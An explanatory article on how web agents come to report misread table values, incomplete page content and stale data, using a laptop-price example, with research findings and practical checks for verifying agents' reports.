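# Reliability failures of web agents: misread tables, stale data, false availability claims, and how to verify what agents report

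## How a web agent turns pages into an answer

A web agent is an AI model that uses search, page-fetching or browser tools to carry out a task on the web and report the result. The model is usually a large language model, which takes in text, and often images, and writes text. Its training data ends at some date, so it needs the tools to look up anything that changes, such as prices or stock. People give agents errands as well as questions. For example, OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* suggests finding flights, checking restaurant availability and comparing local stock. The agent often returns a table in which most values are right, but a few are wrong and look no different from the rest.

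Suppose a shopper gives an agent a list of 20 laptops and asks for the price, stock, delivery date, return window and battery life of each. The answer is a table with 100 cells, one for each value. Each filled cell is a claim, meaning a single checkable statement, such as "laptop 7 costs €899" or "the shop takes laptop 12 back within 30 days". *Needle in the Web* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2025), a test of how well agents find particular pages, uses claims of about this size. The researchers had a model rewrite articles as short declarative sentences, and they count a page as mentioning a statement if a competent reader of the page would judge the statement most likely true. By that standard, a page with the words "full refund within 30 days" supports the claim about laptop 12, but a page with only a link labelled "Returns" does not.

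### From the request to the report

In *Designing Agent-Ready Websites for AI Web Agents*, Elnaffar and Rashidi (2026) describe a web agent's work as a cycle of perceiving, reasoning and acting: the agent captures the current state of a page, analyses it, picks the action most likely to advance the task, and begins again with the result. The agent receives an observation of the page, which can be converted text, page code or a screenshot, and may differ from what a person would see at the same address.

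*AgentHeal* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of agents that run into blocked pages, defines a whole run as a trajectory, τ = (a₁, o₁, …, a_T, o_T), where each a is an action and the o after it is the resulting observation. The trajectory ends in a report. The term also covers the reasoning that the model writes between steps, if it is logged.

A web agent usually starts with a search, which returns a list of results, often with short excerpts. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, the list has only titles and addresses, according to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, so the model must open a page with a second tool to read it. Other systems give the model some text from the results. According to OpenAI's *Web search*, developers can set the amount to low, medium or high. An agent that finds a laptop's price in an excerpt can answer without opening the shop's page.

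Web agents read pages with two kinds of tool. A fetch tool requests the address and converts the file it receives into text. A live browser loads the page much as a person's browser would, runs its scripts, and lets the agent scroll, click and fill in forms. Fetching is much faster. Zhang (2026), in *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, requested thousands of addresses both ways and found a median time of 1.6 seconds for fetching and 19.7 seconds for the browser. At those speeds, reading 20 laptop pages one after another would take about half a minute by fetching and six and a half minutes in a browser. Some products combine the two. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* describes a 2025 product, since retired, that had a visual browser for interacting with sites and a text-based one for simpler queries.

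A fetch tool may also process a page heavily before passing anything to the main model. The one in Claude Code takes an address and a question. It converts the page's HTML, the code that tells a browser what to display, into Markdown, a plain-text format with simple marks for headings and lists. It cuts long pages at a fixed length, then passes the remaining text and the question to a small, fast model. For most fetches, the main model receives only the small model's answer. Anthropic calls this "lossy by design" and warns that a result may omit something because the question didn't ask about it. For example, if the agent asks for each laptop's price and battery life, the reply will leave out the return window, however prominently the shop displays it.

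### What the model gets to read

*Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong et al., 2026) sorts web agents by the form of their observations. Some work mainly from screenshots, which are close to what a person sees but show only the part of the page on screen, so the agent has to scroll to find a delivery date further down. Others get the page code, which includes off-screen text and text that the site hides from visitors. That hidden text could include the price from a sale that ended last week.

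A third group gets the accessibility tree, an outline of the page that browsers keep for screen readers. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) describes a weight field that takes over 100 lines of HTML but only a few lines in the tree. On some pages, though, the tree hides important controls or lists them in an order that a model can hardly follow. It also drops some of the visual layout, and converting a table to text can remove the structure that links each value to its row and column.

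All of this has to fit into the context window, the amount of text a model can hold at once. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* puts an average web page at about 2,500 tokens and a large documentation page at about 25,000. OpenAI limits the context for web search to 128,000 tokens, even for models that can hold more. Twenty average pages would fit within that limit, but twenty large ones would take up about half a million tokens, roughly four times the limit.

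So agents trim what they read. *Read More, Think More* (2026) finds that reducing information has been the dominant design choice, both for the current page and for the history of earlier ones. *Revisiting Observation Reduction for Web Agents* (2026) describes programs that remove scripts and similar elements, programs that score each element against the task and keep the best matches, and models that pick out the relevant lines. *WebOperator* (2025) passes on the whole page if it fits and otherwise only the part on screen. Each method selects what to keep before the agent has its answer, so it can easily drop a detail such as a return window in the small print at the foot of a page. By the time the agent reaches laptop 20, it may have only a line of notes from the page for laptop 1.

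The model writes the report from whatever remains, usually with links. OpenAI's search tool adds citations by default and can also supply the full list of addresses the model consulted, which is often longer than the list of citations. A citation identifies a page, but the shopper still has to check whether the value in the cell was on that page.

### Why a page can arrive incomplete

A web server answers each request with a status code. Code 404 means that the server has no such page, 403 that it refuses access, and 200 that the request succeeded. Many programs treat a 200 as proof that they have the page. Zhang examined what 200 responses actually contain and found, besides real content, six kinds of substitute:

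- a shell, with the page's menus and frame but without its main content
- a challenge, such as a CAPTCHA, which tests whether the visitor is human
- a block page, for instance a notice that the site does not serve the visitor's country
- an error page or some other page, such as the shop's homepage in place of the laptop
- a placeholder on a parked domain
- a consent wall, with a cookie notice and nothing else

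An agent that reads one of these has not read the page, although the status code in its log is the one for success.

Many sites send a nearly empty page, or shell, with a script that fills in the content. A simple fetch retrieves the shell without running the script. According to Anthropic's documentation, its web fetch tool does not support such sites. In an independent test, *Key Findings for Claude’s Web Fetch Tool, Claude-interpreted*, fetching one long tutorial returned the title, a preview notice and the placeholder of a dropdown menu, but not the instructions for Python, Java and four other programming environments. The model detected the gap in this case, which was easier because almost all the content was missing.

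Partial pages are harder to spot. Zhang compared the fetched text with the browser's version of the same page and measured the share of sentences and the share of numeric facts that survived. A page counted as unusable if the average of the two shares fell below one half. That cut-off is sensible for a survey of the web but loose for a shopper, because a laptop page could easily pass with its whole description and most of its figures but no price.

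A live browser fills many of these gaps because it runs the scripts, but on some pages Zhang's simple fetch returned the content while the browser failed to render it or received a block page, a shell or a consent overlay. How a site presents its data also matters, even after the scripts have run. Elnaffar and Rashidi built two versions of one shop with the same products, prices and stock. The first embedded its product data in JavaScript. The second also offered the data in plain files and labeled its buttons and fields more clearly. Three models, all using a live browser, extracted and compared product details much more successfully in the second version. The versions differed in several ways, so the experiment cannot show which change helped.

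Some sites also deliberately block agents. According to *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026), common sites such as Amazon and Cambridge Dictionary intermittently show CAPTCHAs or deny access when they suspect automation, so an agent may be able to read a page in the morning but not in the afternoon. OpenAI warns that a site may block its cloud browser even if the site works normally in the user's own browser.

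Login walls and default settings can change a page without making it look broken. OpenAI's cloud browser keeps its own cookies and sign-ins, separate from those on the shopper's device, so a shop opened in it will not have the shopper's member discount, preferred branch or delivery address unless someone supplies them. Google's *URL context*, a fetch tool for the Gemini models, cannot read pages behind a login or paywall. If a developer using OpenAI's agent tools leaves the location setting blank, the search runs without a location, and local searches may then return nothing useful, according to OpenAI's *Web search* page for those tools. A shop that has no postcode for the shopper may use a default region, so the price, stock and delivery date on its page may be correct only for customers somewhere else.

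An agent that cannot open a page often looks for another source, which may not contain the same information. Liu and colleagues distinguish an exact copy of the blocked resource, a different version of the same work, and a look-alike. For a laptop, the look-alike might be the page for last year's model, which has the same name and a similar photograph but a different battery. In their scoring, the agent must use an exact copy if it can reach one. It may answer from another version only if it says it has done so. If it can reach neither, it should give no answer and say what blocked it.

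### Failures the user can see

The errors that matter for reliability are those that leave a wrong but ordinary-looking value in the cell. A crash, a refusal, or a cell marked "page would not load" delays the shopper but does not mislead them. Good tools make such failures easy to report. Anthropic's fetch tool, for example, returns distinct error codes when it cannot reach an address or hits a rate limit, so the model can relay the problem to the shopper.

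In versions of Claude Code before 2.1.212, the text of an error message from an overloaded service could reach the model as if it were page content. Newer versions cap a session at 200 searches by default. Once the agent reaches the cap, the tool returns a message telling it to continue with the information it already has. The user doesn't see that message and sees only a search that did nothing. If the agent runs out of searches at laptop 15, it may still give the shopper a table with all 20 rows filled in.

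### Four places where the report can part from the world

Between the laptop in the warehouse and the cell in the shopper's table there are four places where a value can go wrong.

| Where the value goes wrong | Example from the laptop table | Errors that belong there |
|---|---|---|
| The page is wrong or old | The shop still lists laptop 3 as in stock after selling the last one | Stale values; false availability claims |
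| The observation differs from the page | The agent receives last week's copy, or the page for another country | Stale values from cached copies; tables that lose their structure; false "unavailable" claims; lists cut short |
| The model misreads the observation | It takes the price of laptop 8 from the row for laptop 9 | Misread tables; misread stock labels |
| The report departs from what the agent read | No page gave a battery life for laptop 14, and the cell has "11 hours" | Unsupported values; "cheapest" claims that cover pages the agent never opened |

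A stale value was once correct but no longer is when the agent reports it. An unsupported value appeared in nothing the agent read. Stale values and availability claims appear in two rows because they have more than one possible origin. One fault can also lead to another. If a shell page leaves out the return window, the model may fill in "30 days" because many shops allow that. The observation was incomplete but contained nothing false. The false value entered when the model wrote the report, so the error belongs in the last row.

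Other researchers divide the process differently. Elnaffar and Rashidi distinguish failures of observation, grounding, execution and decision. Grounding fails when the agent has the right intention but picks the wrong button, and execution fails when, for example, a click misses. Their scheme suits agents that buy things, but it has no stage for a page that is itself wrong, because it begins with how the agent perceives the page. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *See and Remember*, come closer to the last two rows of the table. They had a model sort an agent's wrong answers by comparing them with the text the agent had retrieved. A fact that appears nowhere in that text counts as a hallucination. If the right text was there but the agent chose the wrong item from it, such as a submission deadline instead of a notification date, the answer goes into a separate category.

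That comparison requires the trajectory. Suppose the shopper's table lists laptop 7 at €899, but the shop's page now shows €949. If the saved observation shows €899 next to a different configuration, the model misread it. If €899 appears nowhere in the trajectory, the value is unsupported. If the observation shows €899 for laptop 7, the error came from an old copy of the page or from the shop itself, and the observation alone is not enough to tell which.

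## Misread tables

An agent misreads a table when it reports a value that is on the page but assigns it to the wrong row, unit or set of headers. For example, a shop's page lists laptop 7 at €899 with 16 GB of memory and at €1,049 with 32 GB. The shopper wants 32 GB, but the agent reports €899, which is the price of the 16 GB version.

A cell's header path is the set of row and column headings, at every level, that give its value meaning. If the shop also sells refurbished laptops, the path for the €1,049 price might be "Laptop 7 > New > 32 GB". The unit can be in a heading, next to the figure, or in a note under the table, so it needs a separate check.

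The definition covers any misreading, whatever the cause. Sometimes the model reads the wrong column of an intact table, and sometimes a converter has removed the table's structure before the model receives the text.

Two other errors can look like a misread table in the shopper's report. An agent that opens the page for last year's laptop 7 and copies its 32 GB price correctly has read the wrong table. An agent that finds the right price and delivery charge but adds them up incorrectly has made an arithmetic mistake. Models can also read a table correctly and then draw the wrong conclusion. In *TeleTables*, Ezzakri, Piovesan and colleagues (2026) asked models which of five index numbers stood for four layers of a radio signal. Qwen2.5-VL-72B correctly noted that the numbers from 424 to 703 did, and that 1022 was in a reserved range. It then chose 1022 instead of 513, an error that a cleaner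 table would probably not have prevented.

### How a merged cell shifts a price

Web tables often have headings that cover several rows or columns. In HTML, the attributes `rowspan` and `colspan` record how far each cell extends. This laptop table has a two-level header:

```
<table>
  <tr>
    <th rowspan="2">Laptop</th>
    <th colspan="2">New</th>
    <th colspan="2">Refurbished</th>
  </tr>
  <tr>
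    <th>16 GB</th> <th>32 GB</th> <th>16 GB</th> <th>32 GB</th>
  </tr>
  <tr>
    <td>Laptop 7</td>
    <td>€899</td> <td>€1,049</td> <td>€749</td> <td>€879</td>
  </tr>
  <tr>
    <td>Laptop 8</td>
    <td>€949</td> <td>€1,099</td> <td>€799</td> <td>€929</td>
  </tr>
</table>
```

In a browser, "New" sits above the first two price columns and "Refurbished" above the last two. A simple converter might ignore the two attributes and write one Markdown cell for each HTML cell:

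```
| Laptop | New | Refurbished |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 GB | 32 GB | 16 GB | 32 GB |
| Laptop 7 | €899 | €1,049 | €749 | €879 |
| Laptop 8 | €949 | €1,099 | €799 | €929 |
```

In the second column, €899 now appears under "New" and "32 GB", but that configuration actually costs €1,049. The memory sizes start one column too far to the left because "Laptop" no longer spans two rows. "New" no longer spans two columns, so "Refurbished" has moved above the price of a new laptop with 32 GB. A model might still work out the original layout because the rows have three, four and five cells, but the text contains no warning that anything is missing.

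A more careful converter copies each heading into every column it covers:

```
| Laptop | New, 16 GB | New, 32 GB | Refurbished, 16 GB | Refurbished, 32 GB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laptop 7 | €899 | €1,049 | €749 | €879 |
```

This is also Markdown, and it keeps the full header path.

### HTML or Markdown

Kim, Kang and Jung (2026), in *LTEM*, compared what different table formats can express. Standard Markdown and CSV, the plain-text format that spreadsheets export, have no syntax for merged cells. HTML and LaTeX, a typesetting language common in science, can mark merges across both rows and columns. LTEM, the researchers' own extension of Markdown, adds marks for merged cells.

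They then asked five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, questions about 1,089 synthetic tables, showing each model every table in six formats. Answers matched exactly 81.3% of the time with LTEM, 81.2% with HTML, 81.0% with Markdown and 80.8% with CSV. These differences are small, considering that two of the formats cannot mark merged cells.

The test's design may explain part of this. Markdown can approximate a merged cell by repeating its text or keeping the columns aligned, so the models may have received something closer to the careful conversion above than to the careless one. The researchers also kept a question only if two small models both gave the expected answer, which removed many of the harder questions. The result is good evidence that models can read a well-made Markdown table, but it provides little evidence about badly converted ones.

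Table structure affected accuracy more than format did. With Markdown, accuracy was 84.5% on tables with a simple header row, 78.7% on those with merged cells and 73.5% on those with several levels of headings. Accuracy fell just as much with LTEM, which marks every merge. Nested headings therefore seem to be hard for models even when no information is missing, although those tables were also larger.

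Ezzakri and colleagues tested 20 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 500 multiple-choice questions. The tables came from technical standards for mobile networks, and 28.4% of those in the full collection had multi-level headers. Each model answered every question 16 times, and its most frequent answer counted. These are some of the scores, in percent:

| Model | HTML | Markdown | Image |
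|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 92.0 | 90.4 | – |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91.4 | 90.2 | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 85.6 | 84.0 | 77.2 |
| Gemma 27B | 81.0 | 79.6 | 53.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.8 | 80.2 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.8 | 57.4 | – |

HTML was the best single format for most models, with a lead of six to eight questions out of 500. The two Llama models did better with Markdown, but only by two or three questions. Markdown also needed 42% fewer tokens than HTML, which helps when an agent has to fit 20 product pages into its context window.

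The ranking of formats can also change with the data. On Kim and colleagues' synthetic tables, LaTeX came last, largely because one model, Qwen3-235B, did badly with it. On 515 real tables from Wikipedia and statistical reports, LaTeX came second, just behind HTML. No format is best for every model and every kind of table, so a developer has to test the agent's model on pages like the ones it will read.

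Agents can also make mistakes in the tables they write in their own reports. When Kim and colleagues had models write tables from descriptions, 96.2% of the HTML tables were at least 70% similar to the reference, but only 41.2% of the Markdown tables were. Many of the reference tables had merged cells and nested headings, which Markdown cannot express directly. A shopper can avoid the problem by asking the agent for one heading per column, such as "price, new, 32 GB".

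### Dropped tables and lost row labels

Some programs damage tables much more than a careless Markdown converter does. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) compared three programs that extract the main text from web pages. In the pages they inspected, jusText generally removed tables. Resiliparse separated cells with spaces and sometimes merged columns. Trafilatura tried to write Markdown tables but could lose the contents of cells. The pages were real, so these findings apply directly to any agent whose fetch tool uses one of these programs.

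The researchers also trained language models on each program's output and tested them with questions about Wikipedia tables. The model trained on resiliparse's output scored 11.9%, against 3.7% for trafilatura and 1.6% for jusText. A model from a larger training run without any of the table pages scored 1.1%. These scores measure how useful each program's output is for training. An agent uses a model that already knows how tables work, so the scores don't show how often it would misread a page processed by the same program. Li and colleagues trained their page filter to reject tables such as clothing size charts, so shop tables are probably rare in their data.

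An agent is more likely to get a value wrong when the converter breaks up a table than when it removes the table completely, although the agent may guess at what is missing. In *Beyond Top-K*, Tamang, Vyas and Hazarika (2026) ran four converters on a 780-page financial report from the Indian state of Gujarat. One crashed every time. A second, markitdown, split 5,547 rows of data across 2,589 tables, about two rows in each, and separated the row labels from their figures. A third, cloudconvert, packed as many as 30 printed rows into a single cell. Only pymupdf4llm kept the columns aligned.

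The three converters that finished all recovered about the same 15,940 distinct numbers. Searching for a figure would therefore find it in any of the three outputs, even the one that no longer shows which row it belongs to. For the same reason, checking that a quoted figure appears on the page cannot rule out a misread table.

This was one PDF, and the researchers rated the converters themselves, knowing which one they had been using. PDFs often record only where each piece of text goes on the page, so a converter has to guess the rows and columns, while HTML normally marks them explicitly. Damage this severe is probably less common on ordinary shop pages, but a laptop's specifications are often in a linked PDF.

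### Long tables and distant headings

In a long table, the heading that gives the unit can be far from the value. In the Gujarat report, some tables are in lakh (100,000 rupees) and others in crore (10 million rupees), and the unit appears only in a heading above the figures. Tamang and colleagues found that this heading was typically 13 lines above the figure it applied to, and up to 143. A reader who sees the figure without the heading can be wrong by a factor of 100.

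Many systems split long documents into pieces and give the model only the pieces that seem relevant. When the researchers split the report into pieces of 800 characters, 67.4% of the pieces containing figures had no unit. With pieces of 4,000 characters, this fell to 5.4%. They also wrote a program that copied the nearest unit and year headings into each piece. With pieces of 2,000 characters, the program reduced the share without a unit from 18.0% to 0.3%, but 28.9% of the pieces still had no year.

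A web agent can miss a note that applies to a whole table when it reads a long page in parts or scrolls through it one screenshot at a time. If the words "prices exclude VAT" appear only above the first row of a table with 60 laptops, an agent that starts reading at row 40 sees euro amounts with no indication that VAT is excluded.

The number of wrong answers caused by cutting text into pieces is harder to estimate. Tamang and colleagues asked 24 questions that each needed a single printed figure. A system that picked eight pieces by similarity of meaning answered 12.5% correctly. An agent that could search the whole text and read any stretch of lines, including the headings further up, answered 70.8% correctly. But a simple keyword search over the same pieces reached 62.5%, so most of the gap seems to come from how each system searched, and much less from the cutting.

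### Footnotes, currencies and billing periods

A figure in a table can depend on a note outside its cell. Of the tables that Ezzakri and colleagues collected, 38.3% had footnotes that qualified the values. On a laptop page, a note might limit an 18-hour battery life to video playback at low brightness, or a price to customers who trade in an old machine. An agent that fills one cell per laptop usually has room only for the figure.

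Footnote marks can also cause misreadings if a converter turns superscripts into ordinary text. A delivery time of "1²" days, where the ² refers to note 2, then becomes 12 days. *ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of document converters, counts a footnote mark stuck to a number as a critical error, meaning one that can mislead a reader.

Converters can similarly misplace decimal points. Even the best converter in the Gujarat test turned an interest rate of 11.00% into 1100 because it put the decimal point in the cell below. Errors that changed the size of a number were rare, affecting 11 rows, or 0.09% of those with numbers, but most of the misplaced decimal points were in two tables. Before their main test, Tamang and colleagues came across a system that had apparently failed a question about one of these tables, although it had found the right lines and copied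 them accurately.

Currency signs are easier to keep, but "$" may mean US, Canadian or Australian dollars. The page may name the country only in its footer or a menu, which many fetch tools remove as clutter.

### Reading tables from screenshots

An agent that works from screenshots sees merged cells as a person would, but it has to judge from lines and spacing which values belong together. Ezzakri and colleagues gave vision models the same tables as images and as text. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 77.2% with images and 85.6% with HTML, while Gemma scored 53.8% with images and 81.0% with HTML. When the models received both the image and the HTML, they scored about the same as with HTML alone.

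Header paths seem to be a particular weakness. *Hierarchical structure understanding in complex tables with VLLMs* (Bindini, Giovannini and colleagues, 2025) introduces CHiTab, a benchmark built from images of scientific tables with nested headings. Models must count either a heading's sub-headings or the columns of values beneath it. In the laptop table above, "New" has two of each. Four open-weight models averaged between 40.9% and 49.4%. They all scored a little over 50% on sub-headings, but on columns of values the smallest model scored 26.5% and the best two scored 45.4%.

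People also found the task hard. On a sample of 20 questions, 29 participants averaged 63.2%, compared with 48.1% for the best model. Neither the participants nor the models received an explanation of the task, so some mistakes may come from unclear questions. Each model also answered every question 29 times. The smallest model gave the same answer each time a question was repeated, but it got only about a quarter of the questions right.

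These models are small and more than a year old, and a shopper rarely needs to know how many columns a table has. Further training on CHiTab tables raised one model's score from 43.7% to 75.8%, so training can reduce the weakness. Newer models read document pages much better. In ParseBench-2, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 94.1 out of 100 for tables and Gemini 4 Argon scored 92.8. Text in a browser screenshot is also sharper than text in a scan, but the headings of a long table may have scrolled out of view.

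### Good averages with wrong cells

Most scoring methods for converters measure how similar the output is to the correct text, averaged over the page. A single wrong price or a row of headings shifted one column to the right hardly lowers such a score, so a score of 94 for tables does not mean that 94% of the tables were free of errors.

Doulcet and colleagues wanted scores that reflect how serious an error is. They sorted table errors by the harm they could do and listed 27 critical kinds, including these:

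- two column headings have changed places
- the headings have moved one column to the right
- the converter has skipped an empty cell, so the values after it have moved to the left
- two row labels have changed places

Under the new benchmark's rules, a single critical error must lower the score of an otherwise correct page by at least ten points out of 100, however long the page is. In one comparison, an older scoring method gave 98.6 to two versions of the same page, although one contained an invented table of percentages. The new method gave the version with the invented table 58.7 and the other 100. The older benchmark's method for tables also lowered the score for 80% of harmless changes, such as extra HTML markup, while the new method lowered it for none of them.

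The researchers work at LlamaIndex, whose converter ranked first, and they tuned the scoring on the same test cases they used to evaluate it. The pages are from documents such as financial statements and insurance filings, so the ranking may not hold for web pages. The list of critical errors applies better to web pages, because any of them can occur when converting a shop's table. Skipped empty cells are especially likely, since shops often leave a cell blank for a configuration they don't sell.

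Conversion errors also affect what agents can do with a document. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), a benchmark from the software company Databricks, has 133 questions about nearly a century of US Treasury bulletins, whose tables have nested headings, changing units and many footnotes. The agents used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then their developers' newest models. With web access but without the bulletins, the models answered fewer than 12% of the questions correctly. With all the bulletins available, the agents averaged 34.1%.

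When the agents received the bulletins in a structured form from Databricks' converter, they gave 16.1% more correct answers on average. That gain is the most relevant result for misread tables. The low overall scores are harder to interpret because an agent could also fail by choosing the wrong bulletin or calculating incorrectly. The bulletins are also harder to convert than most web pages. They are PDFs, with scans for the years before 1996, and Databricks removed any text layer.

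None of these tests measured how often agents misread tables on live shop pages. The closest figure comes from tests by Ezzakri and colleagues, in which the best model, Qwen3-32B, answered 94.7% of simple lookup questions correctly. At that rate, about five of the shopper's 100 cells would be wrong. However, the questions offered five possible answers, which made them easier than filling in a blank cell, but many of the tables were harder than a typical product page.

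### Hard cases for the definition

A laptop protection plan costs €8 a month when billed monthly and €6 a month when billed yearly. The agent reports "€6 per month". The figure is on the page, in the right row and apparently in the right unit. If "billed yearly" is a column heading, the agent has left out part of the value's header path. A shopper who wants to pay by the month will be charged €8.

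Sometimes the page lists only the €6 price, with "billed yearly" in a note. The agent then has no better cell to choose, but the shopper still has to pay €72 at once. It makes sense to treat the billing period as part of the unit, making it "euros per month, billed yearly". An agent that reports only "€6 per month" has then misread this table too.

Many pricing pages have a switch above the table for monthly or yearly billing. When the page is converted to text, the text may include both labels without showing which one is selected, so the agent couldn't tell from the table or its notes which billing period the prices apply to. It has to check the switch itself, which usually requires a live browser.

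Agents can also misread starting prices. If the page shows "from €899" and the agent reports €899 for the 32 GB version, it has dropped the word "from", which meant that the price applied only to the cheapest configuration.

Two different figures can both be correct, since a price of €1,049 with 19% VAT is €881.51 without it. An agent that reports €881.51 and labels it "before VAT" has read the table correctly. If it omits the label, it has made a unit error, because a shopper would take €881.51 for the price at checkout.

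The interest rate of 1100 is not a misreading under this definition, because the converter introduced a figure that was never on the page and the agent copied what it received. Accurately copying a wrong price from a shop's own table is not a misreading either.

### Checks for tables

The simplest check is to make the agent state the header path and unit for each value. For laptop 7, the entry might be "€1,049; Laptop 7 > New > 32 GB; euros including VAT, single payment". A missing billing period or an ambiguous currency then leaves a visible gap in the entry. A person can also check the entry quickly by finding the row on the page and following the column up to its headings.

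The path an agent states doesn't prove that it read the table correctly. An agent that received the badly converted table would accurately report the text it received and still give €899 as "New > 32 GB", because those are the headings above it. A model judge that receives the same text may make the same mistake, so the path has to be compared with the original page or its HTML. If the fetch tool has saved the HTML, a short program can copy each merged heading into all the cells it covers and look up the correct path for €899, which is "New > 16 GB". The program only works on real HTML tables, and some sites build their tables from other elements.

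The same program can count the cells in each row of the converted text. The rows of the bad example have three, four and five cells, which is a strong sign that merged cells have lost their span. Some harmless tables will also fail this test, so a mismatch is a reason to check the page in a browser.

Totals can show whether a table's columns are labelled correctly. When Tamang and colleagues wrote the answers for their own test, they worried about copying the right digits from the wrong column. Proofreading often misses this error, because a person who misreads a table once tends to misread it the same way again. So they found a sum that each table had to satisfy, such as opening balance plus additions minus repayments equals closing balance, and checked it on every row they used from the later part of the report. On a shopping page, the equivalent check is that price plus delivery equals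 the total.

Checking that the columns of a table add up to its total misses some errors. For example, one table had columns for revenue, capital and total. If someone swaps the revenue and capital columns, the two still add up to the total. Many product tables have no totals to check against.

Range checks catch values far off the mark, such as a battery life of 112 hours or a laptop for €8.99. They would miss the wrong price for laptop 7, since €899 is plausible. Comparing neighbouring values works better. If the shopper asks for every configuration, an agent that follows the bad conversion will report €899 for a new laptop with 32 GB and €1,049 for a refurbished one with 16 GB. A refurbished laptop with half the memory should not cost €150 more than a new one. This check takes little extra work because the agent already has the whole row, but it requires knowing which value should be higher.

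If an agent takes all its prices for laptop 7 from the row for laptop 8, the prices will still look plausible and be in the right order, and the cell counts will match. To catch the error, someone has to compare the row label with the page.

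## Stale data

A stale value was once correct but is now out of date. Whether a value is stale depends on the period in which it was true, the time of the report, and the capture time, which is when a fetch tool, browser or search engine copied the page the agent read.

Suppose the shop raises the price of laptop 7 with 32 GB from €1,049 to €1,099 on Tuesday. The fetch tool took its copy on Monday, and on Wednesday the agent reads that copy and reports €1,049. The agent has read the table correctly, but the price is stale because it changed between the capture time and the report. Other values in the same copy may still be correct, and the battery life probably is, since manufacturers rarely change it.

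Outdated answers that come only from the model's training data count as unsupported values, even if they were once correct.

### Old values on a page opened today

A recent capture time doesn't show that a page is current, because the owner may not have updated it for months. In August 2026, Walters, Chen and Toni asked GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model with web search, whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal (*Retrieved but Not Read*, 2026). The model searched PayPal's site, received 18 results, opened none of them and answered yes, citing an outdated article on paypal.com. Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March, but opening the cited article would not have corrected the answer.

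Shops can also show old and new prices at the same time. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a small pilot study of how well merchants' sites serve shopping agents, found conflicting information at three of four merchants. At one, the headline starting price was lower than every price on offer for the chosen dates. That price might be left over from an earlier offer or correct for other dates, and an agent that reads only the headline can't tell which.

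Many shops show the old price with a line through it to advertise a discount. *Web Price Extraction* (2026) describes a program with many rules for recognising such prices, some based on strikethrough tags and styles in the page code and others on words such as "was", "list price" and "compare at". When a converter turns the page into plain text, the line through the price can disappear, which leaves "€1,199 €1,049" with nothing to show which price is current. An agent that reports €1,199 has given an old price, but the error is better treated as a misreading than as stale data, because "was" belongs to the price's header path and reloading the page would not fix the error.

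### Answers from search excerpts

An agent that answers from a search excerpt depends on the search engine's saved copy of the page, and the shopper usually can't see how old that copy is. The excerpt may also come from an old page even though a newer one appears lower in the results.

Walters and colleagues measured how often answering from search excerpts without opening the pages leads to stale answers. They used 225 facts that had changed after the models' training data ended, including footballers' clubs, company figures and drug labels. With its normal web search, Luna answered 53.6% of the time without opening any page. In a second test, Luna and six set-ups of open-weight models received the same ten search results for each question, always including a page with the current answer. When the models used only the excerpts, 6.4% of their answers were stale, compared with 1.3% when they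 cited a page they had opened.

Part of that gap reflects differences between the models. Qwen3-8b opened no page in 76% of cases and was also the least accurate model overall. A smaller test on 50 sports claims gives better evidence that reading the page helps. When gemma-4-31b had to find the right page itself, it endorsed the outdated claim 14 times, each time without opening a page. With the same Wikipedia page in its prompt, it made no such mistakes. Qwen3-8b improved less, from 16 errors in 49 answers to 8 in 49, so a model can repeat an old value even when its prompt contains the new one.

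To see why, the researchers examined how strongly three models favoured the old and new club at each layer. When qwen3-8b failed, it favoured the new club for some layers but the old one in the last layers. The prompt in this test also stated the old club as current, which made the task harder than an ordinary search.

Stale answers often cite pages that contradict them. On questions that asked for a source, the cited page contradicted the answer in 27 of 33 citations for stale answers, compared with 6 of 694 for current ones. A reader who opened the cited pages would therefore have caught most of the stale answers, but not the one about PayPal.

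### When old and new values arrive together

An agent that opens several pages may find a price of €1,049 on one and €1,099 on another, and then has to work out which is current. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models do this by giving 13 models with web search 144 questions about changing facts, taken from three existing benchmarks. The best model, GPT-5.4, answered 70.1% correctly.

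To trace the failures of the two best models, the researchers first checked whether the search had found the necessary information. They then gave the model only the pages with the right answer and, if it succeeded, added the other pages back. Most failures came after the search, mainly because the other pages contained conflicting information. More searching would not have fixed those failures, because the model had already retrieved the answer.

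In a controlled version, the researchers chose the pages themselves. GPT-5.4-mini answered 70.8% of questions correctly when it received only pages with the right answer. Adding outdated pages lowered its accuracy by 6.3 percentage points. Adding a mixture of outdated pages and newer pages on a slightly different subject lowered it by 15.3 points. One of these newer pages might, for example, cover laptop 7 in another country. An agent that always trusts the newest page would get that wrong, so recency is not enough to choose a value.

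The researchers also copied outdated pages and gave them new publication dates, as some sites do to attract clicks. When they combined these pages with some invented claims and the earlier distractions, the loss grew to 27.8 points, and to 36.8 points when they also hid the web addresses. The design doesn't isolate the effect of the false dates. But in a separate test, swapping the dates between outdated and correct pages lowered accuracy by 7.3 points without any change to the text, so models evidently rely on a page's date even when it is wrong.

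These facts typically changed over days or weeks. A price that changes several times a day leaves fewer dated pages to compare, so the results may not apply directly to shopping.

### Copies kept by the fetch tool

A fetch tool may return an old copy of a page. These tools often cache the pages they download, which means they save copies to reuse for later requests. Anthropic warns in its documentation that its fetch tool caches results and may not return the latest version.

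Classmethod's *The story about how Claude's Web Fetch tool doesn't necessarily return the latest information* describes a case in which Claude kept reporting that Slack's official documentation gave a limit of 101 rows and 10,000 characters, while the live page gave 201 rows and 20,000 characters. The link was correct, and changing the model and asking again made no difference. The most likely cause was a cached copy of the page.

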